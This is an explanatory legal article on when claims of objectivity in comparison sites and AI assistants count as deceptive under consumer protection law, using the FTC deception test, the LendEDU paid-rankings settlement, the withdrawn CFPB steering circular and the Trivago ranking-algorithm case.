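# Claims of objectivity in AI products under consumer protection law

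## When the law treats a claim of objectivity as deceptive

An objectivity claim is a seller's express or implied statement that its information or advice is neutral, independent, impartial or unbiased. Comparison websites, credit rating agencies and review platforms have long made such claims, and companies that sell AI assistants now make them too. They matter because people who buy advice usually lack the knowledge to check it. Courts and regulators treat some objectivity claims as promises that can turn out false, and others as sales talk that nobody is entitled to rely on.

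In the United States, the main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection and competition agency, enforces it. For decades the agency worked out the meaning of "deceptive" case by case. Then, with two commissioners dissenting, the FTC (1983) drew those decisions together in a letter to Congress, which lawyers call the Policy Statement on Deception. Its test is still in use. The FTC (2016) applied it to advertisements that look like something else, and critics of the policy on AI answers that the FTC (2026) proposed in July also base their arguments on it.

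### The three elements

Under Section 5, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choices or conduct regarding the product. A hypothetical company, Spinwise, illustrates these elements. It sells an app that recommends washing machines, and its home page promises "unbiased advice on every machine". Manufacturers can pay Spinwise a commission, and the app ranks the machines of those that do higher, a practice known as paid placement. Spinwise mentions the commissions only in its terms of use.

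The word "unbiased" is a representation. The list is arguably one too, since a ranking that a company offers as advice suggests that the best machine is at the top. Failing to disclose the commissions is an omission, and omissions count when buyers need the missing fact to avoid drawing a false conclusion from the rest. The FTC does not have to show that Spinwise actually fooled a customer, only that it was likely to mislead customers. But the FTC cannot always assume what buyers believe. In a 1976 case about unmarked souvenirs sold in Alaska, the Commission dismissed the complaint because its own lawyers had not shown that shoppers thought the goods were local handiwork.

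A claim is not deceptive just because some people interpret it unreasonably. In the standard example, from 1963, a few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but a baker who uses the name is not legally deceiving them. A practice is deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers", which can be well short of a majority. If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is responsible for the false one. When a seller targets a particular group, such as children or doctors, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message. Some Spinwise customers will assume that any app that looks free earns its money from commissions. But if a fair number of others take "unbiased" to mean that manufacturers cannot buy a higher place, that is enough to meet this standard.

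The FTC presumes that a claim is material if it is express, if the seller meant to imply it, or if it concerns health, safety or a central characteristic of the product, such as its purpose, efficacy or cost. For other claims, it may want evidence, such as a survey or a higher price for the product with the advertised feature. The FTC does not ask whether consumers' preferences are justified. Spinwise could not defend itself by proving that the machines it promoted were good if its customers would have chosen another machine, or another app, had they known about the money.

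However, the agency looks more closely before it sues over a product that is cheap, often bought and easy to judge, since a seller who depends on repeat customers has little to gain from lying. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, argues that many AI services fit this description, while granting that some outputs are easier to evaluate than others. The argument seems weak for advice, because a user can tell at once whether an assistant is quick or pleasant, but not whether its recommendation was biased.

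### Implied claims and the need for outside evidence

The wording of an express claim establishes its meaning. An implied claim is a message that reasonable consumers take from marketing even though it is not stated, so someone has to decide whether the marketing conveys it. For example, if Spinwise dropped the word "unbiased" and instead showed a laboratory, a technician with a clipboard and a numbered list, it would be an open question whether the marketing still promised independence.

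In the leading decision, the FTC found that Kraft's advertisements falsely implied that a slice of its cheese had as much calcium as five ounces of milk, and more than an imitation slice. Between 1985 and 1987, the advertisements said that each slice contained, or in a later version came from, five ounces of milk, and linked the milk to the calcium that children need. Kraft did use five ounces of milk per slice, but processing removed about 30% of the calcium, and most imitation slices contained roughly as much calcium as Kraft's. The commissioners identified these implied claims by watching and reading the advertisements. Kraft objected that five lawyers in Washington cannot guess what shoppers perceive, and that the agency should need a survey whenever a claim is only implied.

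Judge Flaum (1992), writing for the federal appeals court in Chicago, rejected that rule in *Kraft, Inc., Petitioner, v. Federal Trade Commission, Respondent*. He wrote that implied claims range from obvious to barely discernible, and that the Commission may rely on its own reasoned analysis where a claim is "reasonably clear from the face of the advertisement". He added that there was a compelling policy case for making surveys the normal practice. The Commission had shown some restraint by finding no comparison with imitation slices in a second set of advertisements, which never mentioned them. It noted that the outside evidence did not support one.

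The Commission decides what an advertisement conveys by the method it followed in its 1984 Thompson Medical decision. The commissioners look at the advertisement first, and if they cannot tell with confidence what it conveys, they turn to extrinsic evidence: surveys, expert testimony, or copy tests, in which researchers show people an advertisement and ask what they took from it. Thompson sold a pain-relieving cream called Aspercreme, which contained no aspirin. In a television advertisement, an announcer held up aspirin tablets, a tube of the cream replaced them, and she promised the strong relief of aspirin. Mikva (1986), in *Thompson Medical Company, Inc., Petitioner, v. Federal Trade Commission, Respondent*, upheld the Commission's order for the appeals court in Washington. In practice, the agency seldom goes without extrinsic evidence when the meaning is open to argument. Andrews and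 Maronick (1995) observed that no rule requires such evidence but that it often carries substantial weight.

The FTC would not need a consumer survey to show that the words "unbiased rankings" above a ranking claim objectivity. It probably would need one for a slogan such as "your thinking partner", and Sayyed argues that the agency would have to gather such evidence company by company before it could treat the taglines of AI assistants as promises of neutrality.

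Kraft also disputed materiality, on a point that matters whenever a seller hides bias in its advice. Its surveys showed that 71% of respondents thought calcium very or extremely important in choosing the slices, but only 1.7% said they would stop buying them if they learned how much calcium was lost in processing. Kraft argued that the second figure was the relevant one because the legal test was whether the particular falsehood changes behaviour. The court sided with the Commission, which had inferred from the importance of calcium that a 30% exaggeration would matter to consumers.

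### Half-truths and disclaimers

Kraft's statement about the milk was literally true but still deceptive. A half-truth deceives through what the seller leaves out. POM Wonderful, a maker of pomegranate juice, advertised a 30% decrease in arterial plaque, a figure from a study in which ten patients drank the juice and nine did not. Two later, larger randomised studies, of 73 and 289 patients, found no significant difference between juice and placebo, and POM's promotional material mentioned neither. Srinivasan (2015) upheld the finding of deception in *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC*. Spinwise would be in the same position if it truthfully announced that its engineers test every machine for forty hours, because readers would conclude that the tests decide the order.

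A disclaimer can correct a misleading impression, but only if it reaches the people who were misled and plainly contradicts what they believe. The FTC warned in 1983 that fine print may fail, and that accurate text may not correct a false headline because many people read only the headline. It also warned that a seller may break the law at first contact even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. Kraft eventually added a line at the bottom of the screen saying that a slice of its cheese had 70% of the calcium of five ounces of milk. The administrative judge, who hears such cases first, found the line confusing and hard to notice.

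Aspercreme carried its correction on the box. The judge's findings in the FTC's *Thompson Medical Co* include a government survey in which 43% of people named advertising as their source of information on non-prescription medicines and 13% named labels. In two focus groups, people had the packages for ten days or two weeks, and some still thought the cream contained aspirin.

POM had hedged too, with words like "preliminary" and "promising". The Commission thought these words put a positive spin on the studies and did not qualify results that the advertisements otherwise described in glowing terms. It indicated that stating plainly that the evidence was inconclusive might have led to a different outcome. By that standard, a clause in the terms of use does little to help Spinwise. A line beside the list telling readers that manufacturers pay and that payment affects the order is probably enough,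 though it would seem inconsistent with the word "unbiased".

### Puffery and opinion

Puffery is vague or exaggerated sales talk that the law assumes no reasonable buyer relies on, so nobody can sue over "the friendliest app in the world". The FTC's criterion is whether ordinary consumers take the words seriously, and context can make a vague phrase deceptive. A company that called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" argued that this was puffery and lost, because the phrase appeared among other grossly exaggerated claims and made them more believable.

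Calling a product "unbiased" falls between puffery and a statement of fact. "Advice you'll love" is puffery, while "Manufacturers cannot pay to change our rankings" is a statement of fact that an investigator could check against the company's accounts. A seller accused of deception will want "unbiased" treated as puffery, as the rating agency Standard & Poor's did when it argued that nobody believed its promises. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a policy research centre, made a similar argument about AI when it told the FTC in 2026 that describing the chatbot Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion" resembles puffery unless the company adds a more specific assurance. That seems right for the slogan alone, but it is less convincing where the company also publishes bias scores or explains how it keeps its answers neutral, since readers then have a reason to take the claim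 literally.

A recommendation is also an opinion, and the FTC generally does not challenge honest opinions when consumers understand their source and limits. It lists three exceptions: the speaker does not honestly hold the opinion, the speaker misrepresents their qualifications or the basis of the opinion, or the listener reasonably takes it as a statement of fact. The agency generally treats expert opinion as fact, because people are entitled to rely on experts. Spinwise therefore gains little by arguing that "best machine" is only its opinion, because the company has misstated the basis of that opinion, even if the opinion itself is unfalsifiable. Sayyed draws a similar line for AI. He argues that no regulator can find one correct answer to a question about somebody's marriage, and he would limit deception to things that can be verified, such as whether a system consulted the sources it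 named or followed a constraint its maker had stated.

### Substantiation and intent

A seller can violate Section 5 with a claim that nobody has shown to be false. When it makes a factual claim about its product, it must already have evidence for the claim, known as substantiation. The FTC introduced this requirement in 1972, in a case about a Pfizer sunburn remedy. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review note on the decision, stresses that a claim without a reasonable basis is unlawful whether or not it is true. In a later policy statement, the FTC (1984) reasoned that an objective claim implies that the seller has grounds for it, and that consumers would rely on the claim less if they knew there were none. The requirement also covers implied claims. Evidence gathered after a claim is made does not excuse the earlier lack of it, though it may persuade the FTC not to sue.

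If an advertisement names a level of proof, as in "clinically proven", the seller must have that proof. Lawyers call these establishment claims. For other claims, the Commission decides how much evidence is enough by weighing the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of testing, and what experts in the field would think reasonable. In POM's case, the court required at least one randomised controlled trial in humans before the company could claim to treat or prevent disease, but not the two trials that the Commission had wanted for all such claims.

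Applied to advice, this distinction makes "independently tested for bias" an establishment claim, so a company that uses the phrase must have the independent test. The word "unbiased" alone requires some reasonable basis, which a company lacks if it has never examined how its assistant behaves.

A claim can be deceptive under Section 5 even if the seller did not mean to mislead. Sayyed, who criticizes much of the FTC's 2026 proposal, agrees with the agency on this point and calls it well settled. Common-law fraud is much harder to prove. According to ICLE, the plaintiff must show that the seller knew the claim was false and intended to induce reliance on it, and that the plaintiff justifiably relied on it and was injured. A company that sincerely believes its assistant is even-handed can therefore violate Section 5 without committing fraud. Evidence of intent still helps the FTC, which presumes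 that a reading of a claim is reasonable if the seller meant to convey it. In the Kraft case, the company kept running its advertisements after a television network, its own advertising agency and a consumer group had warned it about them, and an executive urged colleagues to leave the wording alone because sales were growing. The Commission inferred from this that Kraft thought the calcium claim helped sell cheese.

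### Five things "objective" can mean

Every step so far depends on knowing what the seller claimed. That is often the hard part when the seller calls a product "objective" or "unbiased," because a reasonable buyer may understand these words in at least five ways, and evidence that disproves the claim in one sense may have no bearing on the others.

| What a buyer may take "objective" to mean | What would show the claim false |
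|---|---|
| Not influenced by payment | Contracts, commission records or ranking code in which money changes a result |
| Impartial between parties | Putting the same dispute to the adviser from each side and getting different verdicts |
| Accurate | Checking answers against a known truth and finding more errors than the seller led buyers to expect |
| Equally reliable across groups of people | Working out the error rate for each group separately and finding a gap |
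| Politically neutral | Asking matched questions from opposing political positions and finding unequal treatment |

Spinwise might take no money at all and still recommend bad machines, and its accounts would not show the problem. Or suppose a landlord and a tenant disagree about who pays for a broken machine. Each describes the same facts to the app, and the app tells each that the other must pay. This advice is stake-dependent, meaning that it changes with the side or outcome the user has an interest in, even though the facts are the same. Neither commission records nor an accuracy test with every question put from only one side would reveal it.

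Averages can hide a gap between groups. Suppose the app understands 950 out of 1,000 spoken questions correctly. If 900 of the questions come from people with a local accent and the app understands 873 of those (97%), it understands only 77 of the other 100 (77%). The overall score of 95% is true, but the gap is visible only when the data is split by group.

Political neutrality is the hardest of the five to test because people disagree about the baseline, and it can conflict with fairness between groups. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers, objected in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that the FTC's 2026 proposal treats attempts to remove discrimination from an AI system as "ideological bias." An adjustment that made a system fairer between groups would then also count as making it less politically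 neutral.

The vaguer a claim is, the easier it is to defend as puffery. But a seller is responsible for any false meaning that a significant minority of consumers reasonably takes from its words, so an unexplained "unbiased" may expose it to liability for several meanings at once. Context narrows the possible meanings. "Unbiased" above a ranking most naturally means that payment did not influence the order. If the word describes an assistant that people consult about their quarrels, it suggests impartiality between the parties.

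A disclaimer also has to match the meaning of the claim it qualifies. ICLE collected warnings that answers may be inaccurate from the terms and policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. It concluded that a reasonable consumer would have little basis to expect perfect accuracy or complete ideological neutrality. The warnings are fairly strong evidence for the conclusion about accuracy. But a user who reads that an assistant makes mistakes does not learn whether its answers favour whoever pays or whoever is asking.

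### Who can sue, and the tests in the EU, the UK and Australia

Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, but state attorneys general can bring cases under state consumer protection statutes, many of which are modelled on the FTC Act. In most states consumers can also sue under these statutes, though they usually have to show that they lost something. Competitors can sue over false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal trademark statute. In these cases, courts generally require outside proof of an implied claim, so a rival of Spinwise would probably need a survey, even though the FTC could do without one.

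The European Union's rule is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which the member states have written into national law. A practice is misleading if it deceives or is likely to deceive the average consumer, even if the information is correct, and is likely to lead that consumer to make a decision about a transaction that they would not otherwise have made. The average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, which is perhaps a slightly more demanding standard than the American significant minority. The requirement about the consumer's decision serves the same purpose as materiality. Exaggeration that nobody takes literally is lawful, but a trader who took every care may still have misled people. The directive also blacklists certain practices as unfair without any proof of effect. Since 2022, these have included showing search results without clearly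 disclosing that a trader paid for a higher position. National authorities enforce the rules, in many countries alongside consumer associations and competitors, and individual consumers have had a right to remedies since 2022.

The United Kingdom kept the substance of the European test when it replaced its old regulations with the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, but it changed how the law is enforced. The Competition and Markets Authority previously had to go to court. Since April 2025 it has been able to decide for itself that a company broke the law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Consumers have narrower rights, kept from the earlier regulations, to undo a contract or claim a discount or damages after a misleading action.

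Australia's test has the fewest requirements. Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law forbids conduct in trade or commerce that is misleading or deceptive, or likely to mislead or deceive. It does not require proof of intent or separate proof of materiality, and courts ask how ordinary and reasonable members of the audience would understand the conduct. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, competitors and anyone who has suffered loss can sue. A breach of section 18 alone carries no fine, so a regulator seeking penalties must also prove a breach of one of the law's narrower bans, such as those on false representations about the benefits of a service.

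## LendEDU, the loan comparison site that sold its rankings

LendEDU is a website that compares student loans, credit cards and other financial products. In February 2020 the FTC accused its parent company, Shop Tutors, and three of the company's officers of selling places in rankings that the site presented as objective. The company and the officers settled. The case resembles the Spinwise example, except that LendEDU promised objectivity in much plainer words.

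The site described its rate tables, star ratings and rankings as "objective", "honest", "accurate" and "unbiased", according to the FTC's *LendEDU; Analysis To Aid Public Comment* (2020). An FTC post for businesses quotes LendEDU as also crediting its "strict editorial integrity" for ratings that "are completely objective and not influenced by compensation in any way". That sentence made clear that "objective" meant unaffected by payment, a specific claim that would have been harder to defend as puffery than some of the single words. LendEDU also gave readers a false explanation of the order. It attributed its ratings to criteria such as interest rates and benefits for borrowers, according to MediaPost's *LendEDU Duped Consumers With Fake Reviews, Paid Ratings*.

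### How lenders paid for their positions

LendEDU's page on refinancing student loans had a table of interest rates, a numbered ranking of what it called the best or top companies, star ratings and reviews. Lenders paid LendEDU a fee each time a visitor clicked a link to them. LendEDU therefore had a reason to put the lender that paid the most per click where most visitors would click.

The FTC's complaint, which *FTC Finalizes Settlement in LendEDU Case Related to Deceptive Rankings* quotes at length, describes how LendEDU bargained with an unnamed lender that had slipped from first place to third. Nathaniel Matherson, LendEDU's chief executive, asked the lender for $9.50 per click to return to first place, and the lender agreed to $8.50. Alexander Coleman, the vice president of product, later asked for $16 to keep it there, explaining that "we need to justify the move from a business perspective".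 The lender agreed to $15 and stayed first in both the ranking and the rate table.

Another lender moved from fourth to third in both lists after agreeing to pay $16 per click, under a contract promising a rank "[n]o lower than position 3". A lender that had been second for several months refused to pay more, and LendEDU dropped it to fifth or lower. The FTC alleged that payment also raised star ratings and determined whether some companies appeared on the site, which readers could not have detected from the list.

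LendEDU repeatedly acknowledged to lenders that they could pay for placement, while telling the public the opposite. These exchanges made the case much easier to prove, because the FTC had emails and a contract and did not have to decide which lender offered the best loan.

Until mid-2016, LendEDU told consumers nothing about these arrangements. It then added fine print at the bottom of the site disclosing that the "site may be compensated through third party advertisers". Around March 2019, after learning of the FTC's investigation, it added a list elsewhere of the companies that "may provide compensation to LendEDU". The FTC objected that consumers were unlikely to see either notice. The wording was also inadequate, because readers would have learned that companies might pay LendEDU but not that payment changed the order of the rankings.

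### The invented customers

The fake reviews promoted LendEDU itself, not the lenders. On Trustpilot, where consumers rate companies, 123 of LendEDU's 126 reviews gave it five stars. According to the complaint, LendEDU's employees or their family, friends and other associates had written or made up 111 of them. (The FTC's figure of 90% is the share of the five-star reviews; the share of all reviews is 88%.) "Kenny", who wrote that he had been drowning in student debt, was an employee using a false name. "Scott", supposedly a student, administered the company's retirement plan.

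Most of the reviewers had apparently never used the service. LendEDU's loan comparison tool asked for an email address before it showed any lenders, and only 11 of the 126 reviewers had addresses that matched ones consumers had given to LendEDU. The company copied Trustpilot reviews onto its own site and added testimonials from invented people, including one named "Sophia Loren", and listed colleges and graduation years for them.

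These reviews made LendEDU's claim of objectivity harder to check, because a borrower who looked for an outside opinion would mostly have found reviews by the company's own staff and their friends. The FTC now has a separate rule against fake reviews, but in 2020 it treated them as ordinary deception.

### How the charges fit the test

The complaint made three charges. The table applies the elements of deception to each.

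| Charge | Representation or omission | Why it was likely to mislead | Why it was material |
|---|---|---|---|
| LendEDU falsely claimed that compensation did not influence its ratings and rankings | An express false statement | Borrowers could not see the emails and contracts, and had no reason to doubt so specific a denial | The FTC presumes that express claims are material |
| LendEDU did not adequately disclose that lenders paid for ratings and rankings | An omission | A list of the "best" lenders suggests an order based on merit, and few readers would find the notices | Borrowers would trust a ranking less, and might choose another lender, if they knew that places were for sale |
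| LendEDU presented fake testimonials as the opinions of impartial consumers | A false statement about who was speaking | Names, colleges and an outside platform made the reviewers look genuine | People read reviews to decide whether to use a service |

The lenders' payments are further evidence of materiality, because lenders would probably not have paid more for a higher place unless it brought them more borrowers. As with Spinwise's washing machines, LendEDU could not have defended itself by showing that the promoted loans were good.

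The omission charge could have stood even if the site had never used the word "objective," but it would have been harder to win. The FTC would have had to argue that borrowers assumed from the ranking itself that lenders were ordered by merit.

### The order and what it still allows

The order made the company and the three officers jointly liable for $350,000. It bars them from misrepresenting the objectivity of rankings, the influence of compensation on any content, or their connections with companies and endorsers. The order lasts for twenty years, with some exceptions. When the FTC announced the case, each violation of a final order could cost up to $43,280.

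The order does not stop LendEDU from taking commissions or even selling higher places in its rankings, but it requires LendEDU to disclose how payment influences what it shows. More generally, a comparison site that earns commissions has two honest options. It can keep commissions from affecting its rankings and say so, while still disclosing them if they would matter to consumers, or it can let them affect the rankings and tell readers that they do.

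LendEDU now takes the second option for its comparison tables. By September 2026, its pages had a notice at the top that read, "Compensation and editorial research influence how products appear on a page." Elsewhere it explains that payment may affect the order of a table but that partners cannot buy favourable reviews or ratings. On its *Editorial Integrity* page, beneath the same notice, LendEDU promises "clear, accurate, and unbiased information" and denies that financial relationships are behind its recommendations. These statements are consistent if readers distinguish a product's place in a table from its rating, but some probably do not, since the top place looks a lot like a recommendation. Still, the notice is much clearer than the fine print of 2016.

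### What the settlement establishes

The FTC can issue a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law. LendEDU settled, so no judge tested the evidence, and the account above remains the agency's allegations. The case also produced no court ruling on what "unbiased" means, unlike the Kraft and POM cases, in which appeals courts ruled on the companies' advertisements. The order binds the company and the officers who agreed to it, but not other comparison sites.

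A settlement also gives the FTC less power over other companies than a contested case would. If the FTC finds a practice deceptive in a contested proceeding and issues a final order, it can seek civil penalties from other companies that knowingly do the same thing. The FTC Act excludes consent orders from this power, so the FTC cannot use the LendEDU order to seek these penalties from a rival that sells its own rankings.

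The case does show how the FTC reads Section 5. That reading was not controversial among the commissioners, who voted 5-0 to bring the case and, according to the FTC, 4-0 to finalise the order, with one not participating. But the facts were unusually strong, since LendEDU had publicly denied what it told lenders in writing. The settlement gives much weaker guidance on a company that only calls itself "unbiased", or whose advice is biased for reasons other than payment.

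### The wider rule against steering, and its withdrawal

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer finance, took a broader position in 2024, arguing that a comparison tool can break the law by steering people towards whoever pays it, even if the operator never claims to be objective. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2024-01* (2024) applies this argument to websites, apps and chatbots that help people compare financial products, and to lead generators, which collect would-be borrowers' details and sell them to lenders.

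The circular relies on the Consumer Financial Protection Act's ban on "abusive" practices, which has no counterpart in Section 5. Under one part of the definition, a practice is abusive if a company takes unreasonable advantage of a consumer's reasonable reliance on it to act in the consumer's interests.

The bureau reasoned that this reliance can come from the company's words or from the tool's role. An operator invites reliance if it calls its recommendations objective, advertises "research-based" rankings, or says it will "put consumers first". A tool that asks about people's circumstances and then "matches" them with a loan may create the same reliance without any such phrase. People who rely on the tool want the product that is best for them. If the operator uses their trust to send them to a product that makes the operator more money, it may be taking unreasonable advantage. The bureau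 did not think an enforcer had to prove substantial injury.

Some of its examples describe what LendEDU allegedly did, such as giving better placement to companies that pay for it. Others would be harder to spot. In one, a lender pays a site only if it delivers at least 1,000 applications in 14 days. On day 13 the site is short of the target, so it steers more people to that lender, and two borrowers with identical needs get different advice because of the date. In another, a chatbot asks for a user's preferences, which creates the impression that it will evaluate them objectively. The practice may be abusive if the "match" depends on the operator's earnings instead.

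The circular did not address advertising that is clearly separate from a tool's results, and it treated the risk as somewhat lower where an operator takes commissions but ignores them when it ranks products. It applied only to consumer finance, so it did not cover a site like Spinwise, and it imposed no legal requirements of its own. On disclosure, though, it was potentially stricter than the LendEDU order. In the bureau's view, evidence that users tend not to understand how money influences a ranking supported a finding of reasonable reliance, so a notice that users failed to understand would have been a poor defence.

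On May 12, 2025, the CFPB's acting director, Russell Vought, withdrew the circular along with 66 other guidance documents. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) gives three reasons. The bureau wanted to keep only guidance that was necessary and that reduced the burden on companies. It was limiting its enforcement to what statutes require, partly because the FTC and the states have overlapping powers. And it saw no strong reason to protect anyone's reliance on non-binding documents. Vought called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" while the bureau reviewed each document.

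The National Consumer Law Center (2025) told consumer lawyers that the underlying statutes had not changed and that the notice criticised no specific interpretation. The second point is slightly overstated, because a footnote criticises a 2023 opinion on the fees banks charge for account information. But the notice does not specifically object to the reasoning on steering. Courts were free to reject that reasoning before the withdrawal, and they can still adopt it if they find it persuasive.

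Attempts to restore the guidance have failed so far. In April 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced *S. J. Res. 168* (2026), which would cancel the circular's withdrawal. On May 12 the Office of Management and Budget warned in its *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026) that the president's advisers would recommend vetoing resolutions that revived withdrawn guidance. The next day Senate Democrats forced votes on 20 other resolutions against CFPB actions, and the Senate rejected them. The Senate Banking Committee's list of those votes (2026) omits the circular but includes the bureau's 2023 policy statement on abusive practices, which the circular cites repeatedly. Warren's resolution was still in committee at the end of August, according to the legislative tracker Modern Action.

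The ban on abusive practices remains law, and state attorneys general can enforce it against a financial comparison site that steers its users. The FTC can also act, but under Section 5 it would have to show that the site misled people or treated them unfairly. That would be harder to prove against a site that, unlike LendEDU, never promised objectivity.

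## Trivago, the hotel comparison site whose algorithm weighed its own fees

Trivago, a hotel price comparison site, fought its case through a trial and an appeal, whereas LendEDU settled before a judge could test the evidence. LendEDU had explicitly told the public that payment did not affect its rankings, but nobody proved in court that Trivago had made such a statement. Australian judges therefore had to decide whether a comparison site can promise impartiality without using the word, and how a regulator can prove what a secret ranking algorithm does.

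The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Trivago in 2018 over its Australian site. Justice Moshinsky of the Federal Court of Australia ruled against the company in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020). Three judges of the same court dismissed its appeal ten months later in *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020). The findings cover December 2016 to September 2019.

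### A green price and a television campaign

Trivago collects hotel prices from booking sites such as Expedia, and sometimes from hotels themselves, and shows them together. It does not sell rooms. A traveller who searched for Sydney saw a list of hotels, each with several prices. One price appeared by itself at the far right of each entry, in large green type above a green "View Deal" button. The court called this the Top Position Offer. Three more prices appeared beside it in smaller type, and a "More Deals" button underneath opened the rest.

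Until November 2018, many entries also showed a higher price in red, crossed out, just above the green one. This made the green price look like a discount, but the two prices were not always for the same kind of room. The red price was the cheapest deal from the most expensive booking site for that hotel.

Trivago's television advertisements ran until July 2018. In one, a presenter remarked on the many different prices "for the exact same room". She told viewers that Trivago compared over 600,000 hotels from more than 200 websites and made it easy "to find the ideal hotel for the best price". Trivago admitted airing one advertisement 10,933 times in nine months.

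Travellers used the site for free. The booking sites paid Trivago a fee each time somebody clicked on one of their offers, whether or not that person booked, and each site bid the amount it was willing to pay. These fees were Trivago's main source of revenue. Trivago told the booking sites that a higher bid made a prominent position more likely, but the advertisements did not mention the fees.

### How the algorithm combined price and fee

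For each hotel, the algorithm gave every offer a "composite score" and showed the offer with the highest score in green. A low room price raised the score, and so did a high fee per click. Before using the fee, Trivago multiplied it by a "priority modifier", which it said depended largely on the quality of the booking site's web page. Other inputs included the hotel's position in the search results and how often people had clicked on it before. The algorithm did not consider free breakfast, free cancellation or any other feature of the room on offer.

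The algorithm also discarded offers with fees below a minimum. If the booking site with the lowest price offered too low a fee, its price did not appear anywhere, even under "More Deals".

Trivago kept parts of the formula confidential, but an invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose one site offers a room for $200 and bids $1 per click, while another offers the same room for $204 and bids $3. The second site loses points for charging $4 more and gains points for bidding $2 more. If it gains more than it loses, Trivago shows the traveller the $204 offer in green. A third site that offers the room for $190 but bids below the minimum does not appear.

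### What the experts found

The ACCC called Victor Bajanov, an analyst at the data firm Quantium, as its expert witness, and Trivago called David Parkes, a computer scientist at Harvard. Both used Trivago's records for four Australian cities on three dates between December 2017 and April 2018. They exchanged reports, wrote a joint one, and testified together in a closed courtroom.

The experts agreed that in 66.8% of listings, the algorithm highlighted an offer that was more expensive than another offer for the same hotel. (The judge's summary rounds this to about 66%.) In 95.9% of those listings, the highlighted offer carried a higher fee for Trivago than the cheapest one. The experts also agreed that the difference in fees explained the choice of a more expensive offer better than any other factor.

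The price gaps were mostly small. The green price was within 1% of the cheapest in 63.1% of listings and within 10% in 88.7%. When the green price was not the cheapest, it was at most 1% higher nearly half the time. The comparison also included offers that Trivago had filtered out, so travellers could not always have found the cheaper price on the site.

The experts disagreed about how much the fee mattered compared with the price. Bajanov did not yet have the weights Trivago used, so he began by reconstructing the scoring formula. He found that price had the largest effect on an offer's score and the fee the second largest. But he thought the effect on scores was the wrong thing to measure, since most offers never came close to winning. He compared the problem to a 100-metre race, where age might explain much of the variation in running times across a large group but little about who wins,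 because most of the group are too slow to have a chance.

He trained a gradient boosting model to predict which offer Trivago would highlight. This machine learning method also estimates how much each input contributes to the prediction, and the fee contributed far more than the price.

Parkes called this use of the model "critically flawed". He had Trivago's actual weights, so he could change an offer's price or fee and see whether a different offer won, and by this method price mattered most. He explained the conflict with an example from his own neighbourhood, where apartments all rent for about the same amount because nobody visits an overpriced one. A model of which apartments find tenants would give weight to natural light and none to rent, even though a landlord who charged too much would find no tenant. He argued that booking sites similarly had to match each other's prices to compete,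 and the fee then acted as a tiebreaker.

| Input | Share of importance, Bajanov's prediction model | Share of importance, Parkes's tests of changed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Room price | 0.7–1.0% | 45.5–60.0% |
| Fee per click | 52.9–59.2% | 33.8–44.8% |
| Priority modifier | 8.7–18.3% | 4.0–13.3% |

Each expert accepted that the other's method was valid for the question it addressed, and the judge did not choose between them. Even on Parkes's figures, the fee was the second most important factor. The judge also doubted that "tiebreaker" was the right word where the green price was well above the cheapest. His approach seems right, because the ACCC needed to show only that the green offer was often neither the cheapest nor the best, not that price was unimportant.

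In the ACCC's public statement, *trivago misled consumers about hotel room rates*, its chair, Rod Sims, said that the rankings "were based primarily on" which sites would pay Trivago the most, but the judge found only that the fee was a very significant factor. On appeal, Trivago argued that the ACCC had to prove the stronger claim and had failed. The Federal Court of Australia replied that the ACCC had also alleged and proved that the algorithm gave the fee "a significant weighting".

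Trivago also objected that Bajanov's model examined the algorithm's results and not its code. The appeal judges saw no good reason why a court could not infer how an algorithm works from what it produces. That is useful to regulators who cannot get a company's code, but the case did not test this method alone. The experts also had documents describing the algorithm, and Trivago's own expert had the weights and reached a conclusion unfavourable to Trivago.

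*The Deceptive Algorithm in Court*, a commentary from the technology law society SCL, warned businesses not to describe their rankings in ways that do not match how their algorithms behave across the full range of searches.

### Could a high fee be a sign of quality?

Trivago's second defence was that the green offer, even if it was not the cheapest, might have been better in some other way. The algorithm did not look at a room's features, but Parkes argued that the fee reflected them indirectly, because a booking site with an attractive offer turns more of its clicks into bookings and can afford to bid more for each click.

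He tested the idea by searching Trivago himself in July and August 2019. He found 85 listings in which the green offer cost at least 1% more than the cheapest one on display, and compared the two offers on free cancellation, bed size, free Wi-Fi, free breakfast and payment at the hotel. They differed on at least one of these features in 87% of cases. All the statistically significant differences favoured the green offer.

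Bajanov accepted the statistics but not the explanation, because neither expert could see how booking sites decided what to bid. The Federal Court of Australia agreed. It added that Parkes had not estimated what the extra features were worth, so nobody could tell whether they made up for the higher price. Parkes had also omitted the offers Trivago filtered out.

Patrick Smith, an economist called by Trivago, used theory to defend the same idea. The judge gave his opinion very little weight because Smith had not checked it against any data. Smith had also listed the booking site's profit margin, which does not benefit travellers, among the things that could raise a bid.

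Trivago might have done better if one of its officers or employees had testified. Because none did, the judge refused to accept the company's account of how it scored the booking sites' web pages. He also pointed out that, even if that account were true, a good web page does not improve the hotel room.

### How the court found a promise of impartiality

The judge first reasoned that ordinary viewers would take "best price" to mean the cheapest price, because Trivago's advertisements stressed that the prices were for the exact same room, which left only the price to compare. Trivago admitted that some consumers may have been misled on this point.

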